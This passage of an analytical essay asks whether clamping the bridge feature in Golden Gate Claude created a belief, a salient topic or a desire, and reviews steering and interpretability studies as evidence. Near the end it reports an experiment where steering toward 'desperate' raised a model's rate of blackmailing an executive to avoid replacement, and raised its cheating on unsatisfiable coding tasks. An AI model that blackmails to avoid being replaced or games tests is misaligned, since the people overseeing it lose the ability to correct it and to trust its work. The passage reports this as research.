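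Removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models do substantially worse, and Lindsey presents the experiment as proof that the ability exists, not that it is general. Copying is also a weak test of what a model takes a text to be about, because someone can copy a sentence perfectly and still misunderstand its topic. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a subtler false belief about the conversation.

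Another of Lindsey's experiments makes that subtler belief more plausible. He forced the model's answer to be a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. When he had also injected the "bread" vector over the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced answer didn't have this effect. The model was using its earlier activations as evidence of what it had intended, and the injection had made that evidence false.

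Stronger steering can also make a model misreport its input. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Gemma 3 27B a plain grey image, injected a concept by adding a vector to its activations, and asked what it saw and whether it noticed an injected thought. When the vector was 10% as long as the activation, the model never reported seeing the concept. At 20% it did so in 22.7% of trials, and at 40% in 51%. Anthropic's clamp may have been strong enough to cause similar confusion, although the two measures of strength aren't directly comparable.

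However, the researchers injected the concept only while the model was answering, not while it processed the image. Steering can therefore make a model say that it sees a dog without changing how it processed the picture. They also found that injected objects appeared in up to 87% of captions for photographs that didn't contain them, while answers to yes-or-no questions changed much less. If the bridge clamp worked in the same way, Golden Gate Claude could have put the bridge into a pretzel recipe and still answered correctly when asked whether the request mentioned a bridge, but no published conversation includes that question.

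### Which behaviour this explains

The best example of a false belief about the conversation is the greeting that opens Rice's transcript. The model welcomed Rice to the bridge as a guide might welcome a new arrival. Unless something in Rice's first message, which is missing, invited the greeting, the model had misjudged the situation but not its own identity.

This reading also fits Anthropic's $10 example, since the toll is a reasonable suggestion for a visitor to the bridge who asks how to spend $10. When the model told Rice that its role was to provide information about notable landmarks, it may have inferred that role from what it took to be the topic of the conversation.

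This hypothesis is less able to explain the model's response when Willison asked it to name a pelican. Believing that a conversation is about the bridge is no reason to think that a pelican has suspension cables, or that the speaker is made of steel. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the model broke Rice's rule either, since people who know what a conversation is about can still avoid naming it, as they do in party games. The model's "Whoops" in the apple pie recipe also suggests that it had registered that the bridge didn't belong there.

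The model's denials are the evidence hardest to reconcile with the view that the clamp created a false belief about the conversation. If the clamp had led the model to believe that the bridge was present throughout the text, it should have overcounted the mentions. Instead, it denied mentions it had made. Chat models' trained habit of denying fixations may explain these answers, but a false belief that the bridge was everywhere would have made the model more likely to report mentions.

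## Salience: the bridge as a topic that crowds out others

The salience reading explains both the pelican's suspension cables and the slips in Rice's game, which a false belief doesn't explain. In both cases, the clamp made the bridge more likely to come up at every step, whatever the sentence was about, and the model didn't have to believe or want anything.

### A push at every token

A vector added to the residual stream at the middle layer is still there at the end unless a later layer cancels it. The model then scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector with a direction for that token. Let h be the final vector without the clamp, c·d the vector that the clamp adds, and r everything the later layers do differently because of it. The score of token t is then

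z_t = u_t · (h + c·d + r) / s

where u_t is the token's direction and s scales the sum to a standard size. Taimeskhanov and colleagues split a steered model's scores in the same way. Apart from the scaling, the contribution of c·d is the same after every prompt. It raises some words and lowers others whatever the user asked, and nothing in it corresponds to a claim about the bridge.

A modest push can have a large effect because it acts on every token. Suppose that each token of an ordinary answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a mention of the bridge. An answer of 200 tokens then has about a 2% chance of containing one. If the clamp adds 4.6 to the relevant scores, the odds at each token rise about a hundredfold, and the chance of at least one mention in the answer rises to about 86%. (These numbers are invented.)

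The first mention of the Golden Gate Bridge also makes another more likely, because the bridge often comes up again in texts where it has come up once. After a few replies, both the clamp and the earlier mentions make the bridge more likely to appear in the next reply.

### What the later layers pick up

The term r is harder to describe. In the later layers, each attention head computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for each token up to that point. It then outputs a weighted mix of the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which processes one token at a time. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), a study of how steering disturbs attention, points out that steering the residual stream changes the queries, keys, values and feed-forward outputs at once.

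We can still work out part of the effect. If q is the query and k_i the key of token i, the head's weight for that token is proportional to e^(q·k_i), leaving out a constant scale. Suppose steering adds the same vector δq to every query and the same vector δk to every key. The match becomes

(q + δq)·(k_i + δk) = q·k_i + δq·k_i + (q + δq)·δk

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the head turns the matches into weights that sum to one. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering inside attention heads, proves more generally that an equal shift in all the keys leaves attention unchanged, while a shift in the query increases attention to tokens whose keys point in the direction of the shift.

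Clamping the bridge feature adds a bridge component to words like "spend" and "$10". This shouldn't make them stand out from the rest, but a word that really refers to the bridge may attract more attention than usual. This account is approximate, because the model rescales each activation before computing its key, so the shift in the key varies a little between tokens.

Steering may depend less on where attention heads attend than on the information they carry. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, froze all the attention weights of three small models at their unsteered values, and steering toward or away from one type of behaviour lost only 8.83% of its effect. Near the end of the network, attention may hardly matter. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traced a vector added at the second-to-last layer of a mathematics model and found that it acted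 on the output scores directly and through the feed-forward network, largely bypassing attention.

A topic can dominate what a model writes without much change in the model's attention weights. This is compatible with the salience reading, which concerns the topics that most influence the next word and doesn't require attention heads to work like human attention.

### Reading a word or being about to say it

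Some features are better described as false evidence than as salience. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly track what the model has read, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes next. Few of the features it tested in two sizes of Gemma 2 scored highly in both roles.

Turning up an input feature for the word "primary" far enough made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". Turning up an output feature for "hair" made it write about a girl in a crowd with "her hair a mess". The first result fits the false-evidence reading, and the second fits salience.

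Input features were most common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third. Features in the middle, where Anthropic found the bridge feature, tended to score low on both measures. The bridge feature is active when the bridge comes up, and clamping it makes the model write about the bridge, so it may well have had both roles.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) offer a better test by checking whether the model calculates with the changed value. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on a puzzle in which every move changes a hidden state, and had the models write down the state after each move. Then they edited the internal representation of one written state and left the text alone. In two versions of the puzzle, the main model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time,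 compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the model was using the false state correctly as a premise.

They got a different result with function vectors, a common kind of steering vector made by averaging a model's activations on examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 26 times as large as the natural difference in activations in one model and 77 times as large in another. At the natural size, they did almost nothing. When the researchers subtracted a vector soon after adding it, its effect disappeared, so they found no sign that the model had turned it into a lasting state.

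Like the function vectors, a clamp at 10 times a feature's maximum is far outside the natural range, but Shih and colleagues added those vectors at a single token and didn't get them from an autoencoder. The addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model carry out an addition that wasn't in the code, looks more like the edited puzzle. Nobody has tried either test on the bridge feature.

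### What salience predicts

If the clamp mainly made the bridge salient, the bridge should turn up in answers where it is irrelevant, and more often as the clamp gets stronger. The answers should also get worse, because next-word probabilities sum to one, so making words about the bridge more likely makes words that would have served the answer less likely. The model should also have trouble leaving the bridge out when asked to, because the request doesn't turn off the clamp.

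How the effect changes with steering strength can't distinguish salience from belief. Bigelow and colleagues derived an S-shaped curve by treating steering as a change in what the model believes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived one from a theoretical model without beliefs, in which a concept is just a set of words and steering toward it raises their average probability. They then steered real language models toward 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics, and had another model judge whether each response showed the concept. Most of the curves had the predicted shape. With stronger steering, most individual words first became more likely, then less likely as a few words took over.

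They also prove that in their model steering always makes predictions worse on average. For a small steering strength α, the increase in prediction error is approximately

ΔCE ≈ ½ V α²

where V is a variance that measures how unevenly steering favours the possible next words. If steering favoured every word equally, V would be zero and nothing would change. Doubling a small strength quadruples the cost. The proof assumes a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly, but the error of real models rose in the same way around zero.

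A loss of competence fits salience better than belief. Someone who thinks they are a bridge could still write a good pretzel recipe, but Golden Gate Claude's recipe left out the pretzels. General damage from an extreme activation would also explain this, and such damage isn't clearly distinct from the bridge crowding out other topics.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Claude 3 Sonnet's weights aren't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the demonstration. The closest public reproduction comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered Meta's Llama 3.1 8B toward the Eiffel Tower using a feature from layer 15 of 32. The feature's strongest activations were all on mentions of the tower, and the highest in the data was 4.77.

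Following Wu and colleagues' AxBench, he had a judge model grade each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it referred to the tower (C), whether it followed the instruction (I), and whether it was fluent (F). He combined the grades with a harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

H is zero if any grade is zero, so an answer scores zero if it discusses the tower at length but ignores the question, or if it answers the question perfectly but doesn't mention the tower.

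Louapre first added the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, at a range of strengths, and tested the model on 50 prompts at each strength.

| Strength | Multiple of the feature's maximum | References to the tower | Quality of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 5 | Up to about 1 | None | Close to normal |
| 5 to 10 | About 1 to 2 | Increasing | Falling abruptly |
| Above 10 | Above about 2 | Decreasing | Gibberish, such as "E E E E E" |

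The change came at strengths of about 7 to 9, roughly half the length of a typical activation at that layer. The best value was 8.5, but even there results varied widely between prompts.

Anthropic's published example clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum. The equivalent for the tower feature would be about 48, but Llama almost always produced gibberish above 20. Louapre couldn't explain the difference. The effect may depend on the size of the push relative to the whole activation. The tower feature's maximum was about a third of a typical activation in Llama. If the bridge feature's maximum was about 5% of a typical activation in Claude, 10 times that maximum would also be about half of a typical activation.

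Different prompts needed different steering strengths. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", the model pretended to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When he asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, except perhaps a hint of French food and culture, while 11 made the model clearly mention the tower. If the tower is a more likely answer to one question than to another before steering, the same strength can be enough to make the model mention it in one case but not the other.

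This also bears on whether "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" required an unusually strong clamp. Llama adopted the false identity at a lower strength than it took for the tower to appear in its business ideas. In Rice's conversation, by contrast, Golden Gate Claude kept its name while mentioning the bridge in nearly every reply. Anthropic may have trained Claude more heavily on its identity than Meta trained Llama, but two prompts are too few to tell.

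For the main evaluation, Louapre ran the model on 400 prompts at a steering strength of 8.5. It averaged 1.03 for referring to the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. An unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to refer to the tower in every answer averaged 1.55 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores averaged 0.44 for the steered model and 1.67 for the prompted one. Since an answer's harmonic mean is zero if any score is zero and at least 1 otherwise, at least 56% of the steered answers scored zero on at least one of the three measures.

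Next, Louapre clamped the feature at 8.5. The model referred to the tower more, and the other two scores didn't fall. Clamping prevents overshoot, which can happen when adding 8.5 on a token that already mentions the tower brings the feature above 13, well into the range that produced gibberish. But preventing overshoot should have improved fluency, whereas the improvement was in references to the tower. Louapre therefore suspects that other features in the model suppress the tower feature when someone adds it, and that clamping counteracts them. He hasn't tested this, and Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective than adding in Gemma models.

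Making the model's word choice less random and penalizing repetition improved fluency. Steering two or eight tower features at once, across several layers, barely improved the overall result. This is some evidence against Anthropic's suggestion that a single feature needs such high values because the features that usually activate with it are missing, although Louapre warns that his search may have missed the best combination. He says about 20% of prompts scored zero on at least one measure, presumably with the improved versions.

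The results fit the salience reading well. The tower turned up in responses to unrelated prompts, more often as the strength increased, and crowded out the answers. The results also rule out the simplest version of this reading, that the feature's direction just stands for the word "Eiffel". Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features, lists the tokens that this direction promotes most when applied straight to the output. They include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and none of them names the tower. The later layers must have turned the direction into talk about the tower, so the feature made the concept salient rather than the word.

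Louapre thought the model that was given a system prompt, rather than steered, mentioned the tower as if ticking a box. One mention can satisfy an instruction to include the tower, whereas steering applies the same push however many times the model has already mentioned it.

### How unreliable steering is

Other steering work suggests that the bridge was a favourable case. In its October 2024 evaluation of 29 features, Anthropic turned up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 times its maximum. The model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasized gender in its answers. If so, the feature made the topic prominent without supplying the view that bias is bad. Other features seemed to carry a view. Turning up one for anti-abortion positions over the same range made the model choose anti-abortion answers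 50% more often.

AxBench followed in January 2025. Arad and colleagues reprint its scores for a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, on the same 0 to 2 scale that Louapre used. At one layer, prompting scored 1.075 and autoencoder features scored 0.191. Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench steered with many features that have little influence on the output. When they kept only features with a high output score, the autoencoder score at that layer rose to 0.546. Part of the gain came from other differences in their setup, because they got 0.293 without filtering.

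Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Anthropic's claims on Llama 3.1 8B with public autoencoders. They reproduced the basic effect by turning up a coffee feature, which made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the model chaotic in early layers and to do little in late ones. They also object that Anthropic's usable range shows only where steering leaves a model's abilities intact, a test that a feature with no effect would also pass.

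Their best example is another feature labelled "references to coffee", from a late layer, which is also active on "coffin". They turned it down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". These words still refer to the right object, so the steering evidently changed only which word the model used.

So steering can change a model's words without changing its interpretation of what a text is about. The bridge feature probably affects more than word choice, since it is active across languages and on pictures. But the example shows why we can't determine what a feature does from just its label and a few striking outputs.

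### Being told not to think about something

Salience is the most natural explanation for why Golden Gate Claude lost Rice's game. A ban on a topic has to name or describe the topic, so the model has to represent the topic to process the ban.

Lindsey measured this in unclamped models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked each model to write out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He compared the model's activations on that sentence with the vector for the word, using vectors for other unrelated words as a baseline. The word was strongly represented when he told the model to think about it, and more weakly, but still slightly above the baseline, when he told it not to. The basic result held for every model he tested, including Claude 3 Sonnet.

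Promising the model a reward if it thought about the word worked much like telling it to. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads carry earlier words forward fairly indiscriminately, and that the instruction strengthens or weakens this by marking the text as more or less worth attending to. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation of the word faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on what the models wrote.

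Golden Gate Claude couldn't suppress the bridge in this way at the middle layer, because no instruction could lower the clamped feature. Only the later layers could keep the bridge out of the output, and they would have to do so for every token. A model that succeeded 99% of the time would still fail about once every hundred tokens.

Psychologists have found that people told not to think of something, classically a white bear, may think of it more, an effect called ironic rebound. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a similar effect in language models told not to mention a word. The effect appeared immediately after the instruction and grew stronger when the researchers inserted longer text or text with related meanings. Repetition helped the models suppress the word. The researchers traced part of the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers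 that amplified the forbidden word, while early layers suppressed it.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found only a partial rebound. A forbidden concept was much easier to recover from the models' activations than one absent from the text, but generally harder to recover than one the text mentioned without forbidding. Some individual attention heads did respond more to the ban than to a plain mention. The explanation therefore requires only that Rice's rule left some trace of the bridge, which the clamp then overwhelmed, and not that the rule made things worse.

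This account also fits the model's best reply in the game, which kept to fog and "the bay area". The later layers may have blocked the bridge's name but let through words associated with it, much as the steered Llama avoided "coffin" and wrote "casket". But we can't say how many of the slips the clamp caused, because nobody played the same game with an unclamped Claude 3 Sonnet.

### First-person claims and enthusiasm

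One objection to the salience account is that people who can't stop thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge don't usually claim to be the bridge or say they will never tire of admiring it.

On the salience account, the model claimed to be the bridge because the question supplied the subject of the sentence and the clamp supplied the noun, as it seems to have done for the pelican. Llama's description of itself as a large metal structure adds some support, because it shows the same thing happening in another model with another landmark. This account shows that a model can make such a claim without believing it, but it doesn't explain the model's answers to Rice about its name.

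Salience has more trouble explaining the model's enthusiasm for the bridge. Part of it could come from the admiring way people write about the bridge. When Templeton and colleagues turned up the slur feature, the model expressed disgust, which supports this explanation because it shows that making a topic prominent doesn't automatically make a model sound pleased about it. Researchers could test this further by clamping a feature for something people write about with boredom or irritation, such as parking fines. If salience is the whole explanation, the model should keep bringing up parking fines and complain about them, whereas it should sound fond of them if the clamp itself produces a liking for the topic.

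But praise for the bridge is different from statements the model makes about itself. In its last reply to Rice, the model wrote that since it couldn't avoid the bridge, it should "embrace it". Salience explains why the bridge kept coming up, but not why the model gave that response. Explaining the response also requires the model's ordinary ability to read a conversation and give a plausible account of its own part in it. This combined explanation is plausible and doesn't require the model to have wanted anything beforehand. Rice's transcript ends with that reply, so it can't show whether the model then began to steer the conversation toward the bridge on purpose.

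## Desire: whether the model wanted to talk about the bridge

By the end of Rice's second game, Golden Gate Claude had stopped promising to avoid the bridge and had written that it should embrace the subject. If a person kept bringing up one topic, broke their promises to leave it alone and then said they would never tire of it, we would say they wanted to talk about it.

The research paper seems to support this. Templeton and colleagues write that steering can change a model's "preferences" and "stated goals", and their first example after that is the bridge clamp. But that remark is about steering in general, and they say only that the model's behaviour in the bridge example matched the theme of the feature and that the model started to identify as the bridge. A stated goal is also only a claim in the model's output, and the clamped model's output included many false claims about the model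 itself.

A desire is supposed to lead to actions that make the world match it. If the model wanted its answers to be about the bridge, it should have chosen ways to bring up the subject, worked around obstacles, given up something else to do so, and tried less hard once its answers were about the bridge.

### Tolls, bricks and broken promises

Anthropic's own examples, the $10 toll and the love story about a car, look most like the model choosing a means of talking about the bridge. Each time, it brought up the bridge in a way that suited the request, as someone who wanted to talk about it would. But a language model fits whatever it writes to the context, so a bridge that was merely salient would also turn up as a toll in an answer about money.

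The pretzel recipe is more revealing because the bridge fits it badly. A cook who wanted to bring the bridge into the recipe could twist the dough into towers and cables, which would also please the user. Golden Gate Claude instead left out the pretzels and added bricks and seawater. In the pelican example, it had already brought in the bridge by suggesting the name "Golden Gate", so adding suspension cables served no further purpose.

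Rice's ban on the topic was an obstacle, and some of the model's replies look like attempts to get round it. Its suggestion to play with other landmarks may have been an attempt to get the ban lifted, and a person who gave its hints about bright orange and churning fog would be enjoying a loophole in the rule. But the model dropped the landmarks idea as soon as Rice declined, and it spoiled the hints by naming San Francisco, which broke the rule rather than getting round it.

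Losing a game or ruining a recipe counts as a sacrifice only if the model recognized the loss and accepted it. Nothing in the recipe suggests that it noticed anything wrong. In the game, it knew the rule but mostly answered Rice's complaints with denials, concessions or promises to do better. Only its last reply looks like a decision to give up the game to talk about the bridge, and its stated reason was that it couldn't avoid the bridge anyway.

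The model also didn't ease off after bringing up the bridge. Its recipe was about the bridge as soon as it listed the ingredients, yet it went on to add fog, a balloon and pedestrians. A desire for as much of the bridge as possible might explain this, since no amount would satisfy it, but a model with that desire would have had even more reason to plan.

### The argument from strategy

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues in one sentence that Golden Gate Claude had no desire to talk about the bridge. The blogger writes that the model just mentioned the bridge inappropriately all the time and did not steer conversations strategically to produce more text about it.

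A strategic model might have asked users whether they had ever been to San Francisco, or answered a question about pretzels quickly and well so that the user would be happy to hear about the bridge afterwards. The blogger offers no transcripts, but the best-known conversations contain nothing like this.

The argument has two weaknesses. The clamp may have damaged the model's ability to plan while leaving a desire intact. Also, many desires aren't strategic, as when someone with an itch wants to scratch it without making a plan. The lack of strategy is therefore good evidence against a goal that organized the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence against an urge.

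The commenter who remembered the model both struggling to leave the topic and being thrilled by it was replying to this post. The commenter compared the model to people who resist the effects of MDMA for a while and then give in to the feelings, but was thinking of someone who had resisted more effectively than Golden Gate Claude did.

If this memory is right, the struggle counts somewhat against the desire reading. A model that wanted to talk about the bridge had no obvious reason to try to talk about something else. It could have had two conflicting desires, one to talk about the bridge and one to answer the user, as a dieter wants both to eat cake and to lose weight. But the desire to answer the user was there before the clamp, and salience can explain the interference without adding a desire to talk about the bridge.

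The delight fits a desire better. However, the commenter says that users could get the model into these states, so the users were partly responsible for them. Chat models tend to match the mood of a conversation, and an unclamped Claude 3 Sonnet might also have gushed about the bridge with enough encouragement. Rice was not encouraging it, but had told it several times that it was failing to avoid the subject, so giving up was a natural thing for it to write next.

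The blogger also compares steering with intrusive thoughts and lasting fixations. A weak push resembles an intrusive thought, which people usually find unpleasant and don't act on. Someone who spends years fixated on a topic, however, tends to become very good at it and to want to work on it. The blogger guesses that such a fixation comes from a person's system of attention and interest rather than from something that injects thoughts about the topic. By this comparison, Golden Gate Claude's state was closer to an intrusive thought, although the model did act on it. The clamp made the model worse at most tasks, and nobody reported that it had become an unusually good guide to the bridge.

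### "Wanting" without a plan

Psychologists who study addiction describe a state between salience and desire. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review their theory that certain dopamine systems in the brain produce "wanting" for drugs and other rewards, but not the pleasure of consuming them. Drugs make these systems lastingly oversensitive in some people, who then "want" the drug more without liking it more. Berridge's earlier review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this kind of wanting incentive salience. It differs from cognitive wanting, which depends on memories and expectations about what an action will achieve. Incentive salience often comes in short peaks set off by a cue, such as the sight of something associated with the reward. The cue grabs attention and becomes attractive in itself, drawing a person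 or animal toward it. The two kinds of wanting normally occur together, but one can occur without the other.

This describes Golden Gate Claude quite well. The model kept bringing up the bridge without any visible plan, and it told Rice that it "couldn't resist" well before it mentioned never tiring of the view. In the game, it behaved roughly like an addict who craves a drug and sincerely promises to give it up.

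The resemblance isn't enough to establish incentive salience, because ordinary salience would also make the model bring up the bridge and fail to stop. Under incentive salience, a reminder of the bridge should also make the model accept a worse option to get to the subject, even when it expresses no pleasure in the bridge. This effort should fade when the reminder is gone. The fading is hard to test with a clamp, which holds the feature at the same value whether or not there is a reminder. Any rise in effort after a reminder would have to come from the later layers or from the words of the conversation.

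### Whether the model meant to mention the bridge

An intention is narrower than a desire. People can mean to say a particular word without caring much whether they say it. The clamp might have given the model an intention to mention the bridge each time, even if it gave the model no lasting desire.

In the first of two relevant experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey forced a model to answer with a random word, such as "bread". The model more often said it had meant the word if he had injected that concept beforehand. The injection didn't change the text, so a model that judged its intention by rereading the text should still have called the word an accident. Instead it accepted an intention it had never had, since Lindsey had chosen the word. In one case the model made up an explanation for why "bread" had come to mind, then called it bizarre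 and backed away from it. A model's claim that it meant to say something is therefore weak evidence that it did, at least when someone is altering its activations.

It also suggests that Golden Gate Claude should often have claimed its mentions of the bridge as its own, because the clamp was on before each one. The model told Rice that it had pretended on a whim to be in San Francisco, which sounds like one of these invented explanations. But in the apple pie recipe, it wrote "Whoops" and treated the bridge as a mistake.

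Lindsey's vectors may also have resembled an intention unusually closely. He recorded them when the model was about to talk about a concept, so they could represent both the concept and a readiness to talk about it. Anthropic found the bridge feature with an autoencoder trained on text of all kinds, so there is less reason to expect that feature to include such a readiness.

The second experiment comes closer to desire. Lindsey's prompt let Opus 4.1 talk about any concept it liked after answering "no", and it still did about as well. This suggests that it wasn't claiming to detect injected thoughts only in order to bring up the concept, which is the sort of strategic behaviour that users didn't see in Golden Gate Claude.

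So there is no sign that injecting a concept made the model plan ways to mention it. But the sample is small. Nine successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 31%, so the change of prompt could have had a moderate effect. A model with two ways to bring up the concept might also have kept using the first. It would help to know how often a model that answered "no" then chose the injected concept as its topic.

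Neither experiment rules out an unplanned impulse to talk about the concept. Lindsey also asked models what they were thinking about, and some named the injected concept. He accepts that such an impulse could explain those answers. It would also explain most of what Golden Gate Claude said about the bridge.

### Models that return to the question

When the model wrote "Whoops, let me start over" in the apple pie recipe, it seemed to be trying to get back to the pie. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues studied this kind of recovery in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They gave five open models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate a probability or organize a closet, and steered each answer with an autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic. They left out features that were naturally active on the request and features with abstract labels.

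They set the strength separately for each feature so that first attempts would average about 30 points out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku then divided every answer into attempts, counting a new one only where the answer contained an explicit restart. It scored each attempt on how well it answered the request and avoided the unrelated topic.

In one example, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B about probability while steering it toward body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

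Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers. About half of those restarts improved the answer, for an overall recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Steering the largest model with vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect isn't limited to autoencoder features.

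The model's recovery looks like evidence that it kept its original goal of answering the user despite the steering. The passage about standing and sitting was a mistake only because it didn't answer the question about probability, so the model had to compare the two to call it one. If steering had replaced the original goal with a desire to write about body positions, the first attempt would have satisfied that desire.

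The effect was stronger when the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. It then restarted in 31.7% of answers and recovered in 14.8%, so it could evidently still act on a request to resist. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the instruction may only have made phrases such as "wait" more likely, but about half the restarts still led to better answers.

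They also tested whether a restart depends on the model detecting the steering. They pasted the off-topic openings of steered answers into new answers, as if the model had already written them, and let an unsteered model continue. The table compares the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steered, main experiment | 7.4% | About half |
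| Steered, told to watch for drift | 31.7% | About half |
| Unsteered, with a pasted off-topic opening | 7% to 13.5% | About 95% |
| Steered, same requests as the pasted openings | 2% to 3% | About half |

The unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one and nearly always succeeded. So reading the off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect that someone is interfering with it. This weakens the case for taking "Whoops" as a sign of introspection, but it doesn't count against a goal that survived the steering. Someone who rereads their letter and sees that it has wandered off the subject also learns this from the page, and they correct it because they still want to make their point.

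It is harder to explain why the model often stays with the question after the restart, even though the steering is still on. It might do so only because language models tend to continue on the topic of their recent text, which is now the question. McKenzie and colleagues checked this with 447 recoveries, scoring only what the model wrote next under steering. That text scored 8.7 with no helpful opening, 30.4 when the model continued from an on-topic passage of matching length written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own restart.

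On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement (21.8 points out of 45.8). The rest could come from processes inside the model that keep it on task or from the wording of the correction, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations. Wording could matter because a passage that describes the error and repeats the question may guide the next words better than an ordinary passage does.

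Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by 25%, while switching off random features with similar activity did not reduce them. After training on examples of self-correction, Llama 3.1 8B restarted more often but was no more likely to improve. A model can therefore learn to say "wait, that's not right" without getting better at returning to the question, so not every apology is evidence that the model still has the goal of answering the question.

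These results may not apply to Golden Gate Claude, for two reasons. McKenzie and colleagues steered only while the model was writing, whereas Anthropic also clamped the feature throughout the user's message. Most steered answers also contained no restart, although the scoring would have missed a model that drifted back to the question without saying so. Still, the pattern suggests that a topic can push a model off its task without becoming its new task. Golden Gate Claude restarted its apple pie recipe and then failed, as Llama did in about half of its restarts.

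### Emotion vectors and preferences

Some vectors do change what a model chooses. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write short stories in which a character felt it, averaged the model's activations over those stories, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed some of the variation that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

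To measure the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. They converted its choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

They then steered the model on just the words describing half of the activities, so that the emotion attached only to those options. A "blissful" vector raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, while a "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time 77% or 15% of the time, respectively.

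This is much closer to changing a desire than anything Anthropic reported about the bridge, because the vector changed which option the model chose. Even so, the vector may have worked by changing a belief. If applying the bliss vector to the words "format data into tables" made the model represent formatting as a blissful activity, the model could have chosen formatting because it already preferred pleasant activities.

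The vectors also affected longer tasks. In one test, the model played an AI assistant that learns from company emails that a new system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered it toward "desperate" with a vector 5% as long as a typical activation, the rate rose to 72%. Steering away from "desperate" at the same strength reduced the rate to zero.

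Blackmail is a means to an end here, because the assistant uses the affair as leverage to avoid being replaced. The scenario supplied both the threat of replacement and the leverage, and the vector made the model much more willing to use that leverage. So the vector seems to have changed how far the model would go for a goal, more than it added a new one. A strong "angry" vector instead made the model expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Strong steering can evidently disrupt a plan as well as encourage one, which somewhat supports the worry that the bridge clamp left Claude 3 Sonnet unable to plan.

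In another test, the model had to write code for seven tasks whose requirements it couldn't meet honestly. As the researchers moved from steering away from "desperate" to steering toward it, the share of attempts in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one transcript where the steered model cheated, its writing showed no clear sign of desperation.

The "desperate" vector changed what the model did, sometimes without leaving any trace of desperation in the text. A desire should be able to work this way, since people often act on desires without mentioning them. The bridge clamp instead filled the model's writing with mentions of the bridge and had no clear effect on its strategy. If the clamp had produced a desire, we might expect at least some answers that led toward the bridge without naming it.

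The comparison isn't exact, because the model, the strengths and the way of finding the vectors differed. Sofroniew and colleagues also don't claim that the model feels anything, and they found that their vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at hand, not a lasting emotional state of the assistant.

### Steering toward someone who loves a place

The bridge feature represents a place, but a desire needs someone who wants something. A few steering studies include concepts that combine a place with a person who is drawn to it. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses a benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts and topophiles (people who love a particular location).

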